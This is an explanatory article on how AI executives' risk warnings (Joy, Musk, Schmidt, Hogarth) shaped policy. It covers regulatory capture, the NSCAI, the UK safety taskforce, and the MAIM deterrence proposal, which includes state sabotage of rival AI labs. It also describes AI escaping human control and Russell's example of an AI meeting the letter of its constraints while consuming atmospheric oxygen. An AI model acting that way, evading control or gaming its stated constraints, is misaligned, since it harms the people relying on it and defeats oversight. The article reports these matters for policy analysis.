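# AI risk warnings by industry leaders and their effects on policy

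## Who issues these warnings and how a warning can reach a law

Leaders of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry often warn the public about their own product. An industry leader here means a founder, senior executive or major investor in companies that develop AI or supply chips and computing for it. These leaders have said that AI could help terrorists make weapons, put large numbers of people out of work or escape human control. They include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind; and the investor Ian Hogarth. Some of them have asked governments for new rules.

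An industry leader who warns officials about AI knows the technology from the inside but also has a financial stake in it. The person best placed to describe the danger may therefore profit from the remedy, a problem that predates today's AI companies.

### Joy in 2000, Musk in 2014 and 2017

In April 2000, the magazine Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building at the scale of molecules) differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected that knowledge alone would let small groups cause destruction on the scale of nuclear weapons, without the rare materials and protected information those weapons had required. The AI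 risk in his argument came from robots. He thought that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent machine that could build others.

His remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. He admitted that commercial laboratories would be much harder to inspect than military ones.

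"There is no profit in publicizing the dangers," Joy wrote, and in his own case that seems roughly right. The essay brought him attention, but nothing he asked for would have sold more Sun computers or hampered a rival. As the essay went on sale, the reporter John Markoff described him as breaking ranks with a habitually optimistic industry (Markoff, 2000). The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that autumn in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were coming regardless and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil, 2000). This is an early inevitability claim, which holds that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides and that people can choose only how to build it. Joy took his concerns to the Aspen Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences but did not put a bill before a legislature. Researchers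 later used his essay in an experiment on self-interest and belief.

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, took his warnings to lawmakers. He had begun by telling an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that he was coming to favor some national or international oversight (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He was then an investor in AI companies, including Vicarious. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* mentioned these investments alongside his remark that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

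On 15 July 2017, Musk argued for AI regulation before the National Governors Association. In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he first argued that regulators usually arrive years after bad things happen and the public protests. He said society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft and drugs because their failures harmed some people but didn't threaten civilization, whereas with AI it would be too late to react after the harm. He also argued that no company can slow down alone because it expects a rival to crush it, so only a regulator can slow all of them together. He wanted an agency that would first learn what the companies were doing and then write rules. According to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, he predicted that AI companies would "squawk", adding "most of them,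 not mine".

Musk also met several governors privately in Rhode Island that day, and SBS News' *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* (2017) reported that they discussed state laws that stop Tesla from selling cars directly to buyers. He was asking for lighter rules on selling his main product while calling for heavier rules on AI. He also had a growing stake in AI. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, puts his gifts to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at about 38 million dollars. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's own AI work, and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. (He later sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission and lost before a jury, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.) In 2024, after founding xAI, he publicly supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety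 bill.

Musk's day with the governors is a clear example of a conflict of interest, a situation in which a speaker's income, shares or position could depend on what the audience does with the advice. The term applies even if Musk never thought about his companies while he spoke about AI.

Joy and Musk also framed the problem differently, meaning that each emphasized some causes and remedies and obscured others. Joy saw the danger in knowledge itself, which makes limits on research look like the natural answer. Musk saw it in a race between companies, which suggests the need for a regulator. An official who accepts either framing has fewer remedies in mind before anyone starts drafting a law. This is a form of agenda setting, which is influence over the problems and remedies lawmakers consider rather than over what they enact.

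### Regulatory capture and its channels

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. People who distrust executives' warnings usually have in mind a version that goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, in which established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep newcomers out.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition of capture. A policy must go against the public interest, and it must do so because industry influenced policymakers through an identifiable mechanism. Lobbying that leads to a good law does not count, nor does a bad law that officials wrote without industry influence. Lobbying that weakens or kills a rule can count as capture.

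To find out which mechanisms matter in the United States, the researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, four of them in Europe, with congressional staff, academics, and think-tank and advocacy experts. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which ones companies were using. Six mechanisms came up most often in the interviews.

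- Agenda setting, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies hold workshops for officials on which harms matter, or argue that regulation would cost America an "arms race" with China. Interviewees also worried that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, become the template from which lawmakers start.
- Advocacy, in 13. This covers private meetings, dinners, panels and the work of trade associations. Industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much cooler towards it in private.
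- Academic capture, in 10. Companies pay for laboratories and professorships and own the computing power that researchers need. They need not change anyone's mind, since they can promote academics who already agree with them.
- Information management, in 9. Companies know far more about their systems than governments do. They can withhold what is awkward, such as the contents of training data, and release flattering examples.
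- Status, in 7. Officials defer to people who build the technology, and some enjoy being close to a famous executive.
- Media capture, in 7. Companies buy sponsored articles, co-host events with news outlets and befriend journalists, although two experts remarked that the press can also be very hostile to technology firms.

Fewer experts mentioned other mechanisms. Four pointed to donations and gifts. Some described a revolving door, in which congressional staff leave to lobby for companies they had dealt with, and others described industry influence on private auditors and standards bodies. Procedural delay and overwhelming officials with documents were each raised by only one expert.

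An executive's public warning can influence policy without a lobbyist, through agenda setting, status and the press, which are harder to trace than a donation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 written comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. This gives little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with written evidence. Tran and colleagues note that industry has larger advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Executives deliver their warnings through the last two.

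The interviews only weakly support the popular account of regulatory capture. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024. The majority feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly matter to newcomers who would need a billion dollars to train a model anyway. The sample was small and not random, and almost no AI rules were yet in force, so these are informed opinions about an early stage of regulation.

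*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes one way it can happen honestly: lawmakers hurry to respond to public anxiety, they know that they lack expertise, and the people who have it work for the dominant companies.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a coalition of this kind in 1983. Baptists campaigned for the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, but the Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had a financial motive to help the law survive. Yandle suggested that regulation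 lasts when it has both kinds of supporter, and that the details of a rule deserve attention because they are the source of the profit.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists were people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if government approval protected a few large vendors from start-ups and open-source software. He added that some apparent Baptists are paid, through salaries or grants, to spread alarm. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis.

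The argument doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, because a bootlegger's profit has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. Even if every chief executive who warns about AI hoped to gain from it, the danger could be real and a rule against it could be worth having. Andreessen also has the opposite conflict of interest, because his firm invests in AI start-ups. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of regulatory capture, and their examples include the firm's evidence to the British House of Lords and another 2023 essay by Andreessen. The firm also announced that year that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology. Opponents of regulation include bootleggers too, along with Baptists who believe in open software on principle.

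Whether a rule favours large firms depends partly on how much it costs relative to a firm's size. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to buy an outside audit that costs 5 million dollars a year. Because the price is the same for every firm, the burden is heavier for smaller ones. Exempting firms with revenue below 500 million dollars would spare them that cost.

| Firm's yearly revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
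|---|---|---|
| 10 billion dollars | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 600 million dollars | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 10 million dollars | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm carries a burden a thousand times heavier than the largest firm's and may well close, so the largest firm's chief executive could support the law purely out of greed. With the exemption, the same executive would be asking to take on costs that small rivals avoid. Regulatory capture is then a much less convincing explanation for that support, at least as a way to hurt start-ups, though it remains somewhat plausible as a way to hurt the middle firm.

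The measure used for the threshold matters too. If the law exempted firms that use little computing power for training, a start-up with little revenue but one enormous training run would have to pay. The cost may also differ between firms of the same size. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they spend nothing new while competitors have to catch up. In the example, a large firm that already buys the audit would pay nothing extra, while an equally large rival that does not would pay 5 million dollars. It therefore helps to know what an executive said about the threshold and what the executive's company was already doing when the bill appeared.

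### Three readings of an executive's warning

A warning can serve as advertising, because saying that a product might end civilization implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may interest investors, customers and recruits. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists, among the field's live disagreements, whether companies gain from attention to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something close to it. The critics it summarizes call the talk hype that draws regulators away from harms already happening. If advertising is the whole explanation, we would expect the people issuing warnings to stay vague about remedies, and to lose interest or turn hostile once a legislature proposes binding rules. We would also expect the warnings to cluster around funding rounds and product launches.

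A warning can be a bid for favourable rules. An author with that aim has good reason to be specific. Such an author would probably support licences and fixed costs, oppose exemptions for small rivals, and quickly change position if an amendment moved the burden onto the author's own company, for instance by making it legally liable for damage. The company's private lobbying would probably follow its interests even where the author's public speeches did not.

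The author may also be sincere. Sincere authors should be willing to act against their own interests, by supporting rules that bind their company and spare its competitors, and perhaps by resigning or giving up a fortune. They should also say the same thing in private as in public. Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his work on software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous. But sincerity does not clearly predict that the author will stop building AI. Someone who accepts the inevitability claim can conclude that careful people ought to lead the development of AI, and will then behave much like someone who wants to win. This is the weakest point of any test that judges motives by conduct, because founding an AI company fits all three explanations.

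All three explanations can be true of one person at once. An executive may fear the technology, prefer the remedy that happens to suit the company, and notice that investors liked the speech. One think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some people in the industry may genuinely support regulation while others with more selfish aims co-opt their positions, by accident or design. Musk's later record is also mixed. His support for SB 1047 while he owned an AI company fits sincere concern, but his founding of xAI six years after he asked for a regulator to slow everyone down fits a competitor's motives at least as well. A person's conduct can make one explanation more or less likely, but it seldom rules out the other two.

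### Four checks of policy effect

A warning can lead to a good law even if its motive is cynical, and a sincere warning can have no effect. Four checks, which apply to every case, help distinguish influence from coincidence.

One test of whether a warning influenced a law is whether the warning came first. This is often hard to determine, since officials may have begun drafting months before they published anything, and an executive who knows of the draft can call for rules that are already being drafted.

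If an official text shares a phrase, an unusual remedy or a numerical threshold with a warning, that is better evidence of influence than a shared topic. Tran and colleagues repeat a caution from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that agreement between a rule and a group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. The same applies to any kind of influence, because the group and the regulator may have reached the same view separately.

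Ministers, staff and drafters can say whether a warning influenced them, but they have reasons to name a celebrated executive and leave out a civil servant. Formal acknowledgement can be equally weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies mention comments so that they can defend their decisions in court.

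Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a warning, so they have to judge its effect by comparison. They can look at what other governments did without hearing the warning, who else was saying the same thing, and what was already under way.

The checks can be applied to Musk's appeal to the governors, though the evidence is thin. The timing suggests that he had an effect, at least in Colorado, where Governor John Hickenlooper began looking into what states could do within days of the speech. Hickenlooper gave Musk full credit. In an interview in KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said he had thought about the speech more than anything else he heard that weekend. He also compared being in the room to being in the presence of Edison or Alexander Graham Bell, which is a clear example of the status channel. There was no official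 text to compare with the warning, only Hickenlooper's idea that governors of both parties might work through possible solutions together. Doug Ducey of Arizona heard the same speech and objected to writing rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Hickenlooper might have taken up AI anyway, since Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had already given similar warnings, but he spoke only of Musk's. The evidence supports the modest claim that Musk put AI on one governor's agenda.

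## Eric Schmidt and the argument from competition with China

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised the president and Congress until October 2021. Unlike Musk, who had asked the governors for a regulator that would slow every company down, Schmidt asked Washington to help American companies go faster, because he stressed the danger of China taking the lead.

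### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in August 2018, in its annual defense authorization act, to consider how the United States could "advance the development" of AI for security and defense. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the subjects Congress assigned included competitiveness, technological advantage, investment, military risks and ethics. Congress had therefore made competition part of the commission's work before Schmidt had any say in it.

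Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, lists the members, including Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, who led Microsoft's research laboratories; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. Their four companies were rivals in cloud computing, and WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) pointed out that they competed for Pentagon contracts. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry. EPIC's list supports his claim, but only by a narrow majority if its two venture investors count as industry.

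The commission met in private for its first year. EPIC sued in September 2019. A federal judge ruled that the commission had to release records, and ruled in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings. The commissioners later cited their five public sessions and 2,500 pages of released material as signs of their commitment to transparency.

The final report of Schmidt's commission came out in March 2021 and ran to 756 pages, including draft laws and executive orders. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) summarized it for two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony*. They wanted the Pentagon to be ready for AI-enabled warfare by 2025, a new academy to train government technologists, and a White House council on technology led by the vice president. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and civilian spending on AI research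 to double every year until it reached 32 billion dollars in 2026, which implies 2 billion in 2022. Schmidt's summary in VentureBeat was that America needed "more money, more talent, stronger leadership".

The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the defense act of December 2020, which Congress passed three months before the commission's final report. The table compares some of the main requests with what followed.

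| Request | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bring more technology-company staff into the Pentagon through an exchange programme | Congress agreed in December 2020 |
| Have the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report to the deputy secretary of defense | Congress agreed in December 2020 |
| Pay for chip factories in the United States | The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about 52 billion dollars for the chip industry |
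| Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, together with allies | The Commerce Department issued broad controls in October 2022 |
| Raise civilian AI research to 32 billion dollars a year | Spending was already far below the planned path by 2024 |
| Require impact assessments for AI that federal agencies use | The Biden administration ordered them for higher-risk uses in March 2024 |

### How the argument works

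Schmidt argues that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands and that China will build it whatever the United States does. He concludes that Americans will be safe only if their country leads, which requires the government to spend more and adopt AI faster. In their testimony, the commissioners said that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, and that people could not fend off AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids without AI of their own. Schmidt told a congressional hearing in February 2021 that Chinese leadership in key technologies was "a national crisis".

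Events have largely supported the second claim, that China will build AI anyway. In October 2026 Schmidt put the American lead at about six months, down from one to two years not long before, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). But the commissioners' remedies include export controls, which would have little point unless the United States could partly influence China's pace. If pressure can slow China, an agreement might in principle slow both countries, even if China cannot be stopped.

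The step from American leadership to safety is harder to justify. A lead helps against a hostile government that would use AI as a weapon, but it gives no protection against an American system that its makers fail to control, unless they use some of the lead to make it safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended a lead over China partly on the ground that it gives developers time to do this. A six-month lead gives them little time, and a company that fears falling behind may not want to use any of it. The argument therefore depends on the leader being careful, and the commissioners offered little reason to expect this beyond American values and the Pentagon's existing procedures.

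Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, rejects a more basic premise of the argument. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, she asked whether pursuing military dominance creates some of the hostility it is supposed to protect against. If she is right, spending public money on a race makes the rival more dangerous.

### Which remedies the argument favours

People who accept Schmidt's framing will tend to favour research grants, chip factories, military contracts, skilled immigration and export controls. They will see any measure that slows American developers as helping China, which gives them a reason to oppose licences, pauses and liability before examining the details.

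The commissioners did recommend safeguards, including testing for military AI, privacy and civil liberties reviews, and a task force to consider legal restrictions. They also wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. But they judged a global ban on autonomous weapons neither feasible nor in America's interest. Their safeguards mostly governed how federal agencies use AI, and they proposed no limit on what a company could train or sell. EPIC had asked them for binding limits, but they did not recommend any.

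Schmidt went further when he spoke for himself, saying in a December 2021 interview that the government should "wait until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI, because China was not stopping for regulation. Musk had told the governors the opposite. When researchers and some executives called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Schmidt objected that it would "simply benefit China". The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* includes both of Schmidt's remarks. His picture of an unregulated China was wrong. In the same month as his interview, Chinese authorities issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, and in 2023 they added rules for generative AI, including security assessments for some public services. China still narrowed the gap with the United States, so regulation of at least that kind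 did not stop it from competing.

Schmidt also argued for leaving the rules to companies because of their expertise, saying on television in May 2023, "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." Fortune (2023) reported that he preferred an agreement among the leading developers to avoid a race to the bottom.

Sarah West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress "a convenient narrative". In remarks published by the institute, she said it shifts accountability from elected officials to the industry that benefits. Schmidt is right that companies know things about their models that officials do not, but legislators also regulate aircraft and medicines without being able to design them, by hiring people who understand them and requiring companies to disclose what they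 know. Schmidt's own commission is evidence against his argument, because Congress appointed a panel with most members from outside the technology industry and within about two years had a long report and draft laws from it.

### From the Kissinger books to *Superintelligence Strategy*

Schmidt's books are less combative than his testimony. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Much of it concerns what happens to human knowledge when machines reach conclusions that people cannot explain. The book calls for rival powers to discuss limits on military AI, as nuclear powers had discussed missiles, but concedes that software is much harder to count and inspect. It also argues that a society trying to halt AI would only leave its future to others. *Genesis* (2024), written with Kissinger and the former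 Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year after Kissinger's death. It deals more with machines that surpass people and the risk that a race ends in the supremacy of one power or in a loss of human control. Between the two books, Schmidt also joined Mustafa Suleyman in proposing an international scientific panel on AI.

In March 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a much more specific paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), on what states should do about AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts.

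*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three existing strategies. It describes leaving developers alone, without even testing for weapons capabilities, as neither credible nor coherent. That is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's advice in 2021 to wait for something bad to happen. The paper argues that a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify the other's compliance. It also opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional advisory commission on China had recommended, arguing that China would see the site from space and would not wait for the result.

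Their alternative is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument for it depends on the prospect of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A state that did this first might gain weapons that no other state could counter, or it might lose control of the system. Its rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they will want to stop the project before it finishes.

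*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that states can sabotage a rival's AI projects. Spies can read a laboratory's messages, insiders can tamper with training data, and hackers can damage cooling or power. As a last resort, a state can hit a data centre with a missile. Putting the largest centres underground would add years to construction and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the paper, a government that understands this will expect sabotage and hold back from a bid for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, the paper suggests that states agree on a ladder of escalation, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. It also suggests tracking advanced chips as closely as enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

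This is a large change from 2021, when the commissioners treated winning as the route to safety. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an all-out attempt to win as a main source of danger, because officials who dread defeat might accept a more than ten percent chance of losing control. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues still want American chip factories, more military AI and export controls, and they still consider a voluntary halt unworkable.

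The most serious objection is that rivals may not be able to see what they are supposed to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project, starting a needless conflict. The opposite error is to miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. Arnold points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model cost much less than American models and surprised officials in Washington in January 2025. Work spread across many laboratories is also harder to watch, and a sudden breakthrough could leave no time to respond. Each side might then decide to strike early because it expects the other to.

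Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They argue that inspections and agreed warnings would help, and they cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague thresholds, since nobody has tested exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

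The reply succeeds against critics who assume that a race without MAIM would be calm. It defends MAIM's stability less well, because Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad information could push states into early or mistaken attacks, and the inspections that would fix this do not yet exist at the scale required. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if laboratories become hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have proposed less violent ways to avoid a race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, while Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance. One can therefore take competition with China seriously without concluding that the United States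 must race or threaten sabotage.

### Schmidt's investments during public service

Schmidt invested in AI companies while he advised the government on AI. A CNBC investigation of October 2022, republished by Newsio, found that he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. Scoop's *Eric Schmidt*, a hostile opinion piece about those findings, puts the total at more than 50, which probably includes investments by his funds. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Eric Schmidt*, a critical profile, his venture firm Innovation Endeavors backed companies that won federal contracts worth millions of dollars while he led the commission and a Pentagon advisory board. The firm also invested in Rebellion Defense, which makes military AI software.

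Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at the Project on Government Oversight, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest". By the definition used here, Shaub was right, because Schmidt recommended public spending on a sector in which he held shares. CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken ethics rules or the law. His spokesperson told WIRED that the government had appointed him for his expertise and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork. That paperwork ran to 38 pages, far more than any other commissioner's, and EPIC reports that the government withheld all of it from the public. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon had handled Schmidt's possible conflicts.

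Schmidt also had money tied to Chinese AI companies. The Tech Transparency Project found that in 2019 his family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, which invests in many of them. Two years later, the commission's final report cited Hillhouse as an example of the competition the West faced. The investment is poor evidence that Schmidt exaggerated the threat for profit, though it looks hypocritical. Tougher American policy would tend to lower the value of Chinese AI companies, so the holding gave him a small reason to play the threat down. It was also tiny compared with his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $39.2 billion in 2026. His American investments are the more relevant conflict of interest, because they could gain from the spending he recommended.

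Emails obtained by the Tech Transparency Project show that an employee of Schmidt's private venture asked commission staff to suggest people he could meet about AI "in a personal capacity" on his trip to China in November 2019. A research director agreed to help. Federal rules bar advisers like Schmidt from using staff time for private purposes, though the emails do not show what the staff suggested. Schmidt's think tank declined to comment. During the trip, according to a Chinese university's summary, he told a former deputy foreign minister that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. In 2026 he still said publicly that China was not an enemy. This view is compatible with his warnings in Washington, but what he told members of Congress was much more alarming.

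Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as its head. Fortune (2025) described Schmidt as its chair and main funder. In 2022 Politico reported that his foundation had also put money into the White House science office, and The Verge noted in *Ex-Google CEO funneled money into the White House science office* that this raised ethical concerns. Schmidt drafted recommendations as a public official and then funded an organization that kept promoting them, whereas most executives who warn about AI have to persuade officials from outside government.

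Schmidt did not ask for licences that would shut out start-ups, so the usual theory of regulatory capture does not fit him well. His companies stood to gain from public money and from the absence of rules. In 2021 Meredith Whittaker, then at AI Now, criticised the commission as a conflicted body whose proposals might bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Funding, export controls and safety rules

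The four checks lead to different conclusions for different policies. The commission's influence is clearest in the Pentagon provisions of December 2020. The commissioners made their recommendations before Congress acted, and the match on a named exchange programme and a changed reporting line is too specific to be coincidence. However, Congress was unusually ready to listen, because it had asked for the advice and leaders of its committees had picked most of the commissioners.

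The case that the commission influenced policy is weaker for chip factories. Senators had introduced a bill to subsidize them in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report, and a chip shortage during the pandemic and lobbying by chip companies also built support for the subsidies. The commission probably added to support that already existed. Its largest request for money, the 32 billion dollars a year for civilian research, mostly failed.

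Export controls also began before the commission had published any advice. The Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019. The controls of October 2022 did cover chipmaking equipment, as the commission had recommended, but went beyond its goal of a two-generation lead. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the lead should be as large as possible. He was speaking at a summit held by Schmidt's think tank, which suggests that Schmidt had access to officials. Schmidt has claimed some of the credit, saying that he and others in government worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China and that the policy seemed to work but has begun to fail, according to ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026).

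Schmidt's effect on safety rules is the hardest to measure, because it would consist mainly of laws that Congress did not pass. The impact assessments of 2024 resemble a commission proposal, but they came three years later, and civil liberties groups had wanted similar things. The commissioners proposed no binding limits on private developers, so there is no text to compare with later rules. Washington is generally reluctant to regulate technology companies and might have held back even without Schmidt. Still, he had been warning Congress about competition with China since 2019, when he held a federal title, years before Wei and colleagues heard about the industry's "arms race" argument in their interviews.

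## Ian Hogarth's newspaper essay and the British AI safety institute

Ian Hogarth published his warning as a private investor, unlike Eric Schmidt, who already held a federal post when he warned Congress about China. About two months after Hogarth's essay appeared, the British government put him in charge of its AI safety research. He had founded the concert website Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field.

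### "We must slow down the race to God-like AI"

The Financial Times published Hogarth's essay in April 2023. It opens with a machine learning researcher telling him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, might arrive at any time "from now onwards". Hogarth noted that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more, as Al-Sibai recounts in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*. He thought of his four-year-old son, then grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight.

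Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He accepted that nobody had built one. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) distinguishes the harm AI already does to particular groups from a disaster that could quickly affect everyone. Hogarth illustrated the disaster with a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic and forbids toxic by-products and harm to fish. The AI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

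Hogarth disclosed his stake, writing that he was "part of this community" and had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he explained that spending time with founders had shown him where the technology was going before the public could see it, so the investments that gave him a conflict of interest also led to his concern. He planned to back start-ups that would develop AI more responsibly, but had won over few fellow investors.

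Like Musk, Hogarth framed the problem as a race between companies. He rejected the claim of inevitability, writing that "we are not powerless to slow down this race", though he expected it to continue until a catastrophe woke up the public and governments. He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In the essay he asked companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. His most radical proposal was an "island", a sealed and heavily guarded facility for any attempt to build God-like AI. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing built there could be sold until its makers had proved it safe.

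### From the essay to Bletchley Park

Most of the dates below come from *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT |
| Mid-April | The Financial Times publishes Hogarth's essay |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce an initial £100 million |
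| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |
| 7 September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the government turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute |
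| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute |

The taskforce predates the essay. In April ministers wanted it to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe models, but by June Hogarth was telling researchers that he had "£100m to spend on AI safety", in a message quoted in the forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, later conceded to a UK parliamentary committee that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety after its March 2023 white paper.

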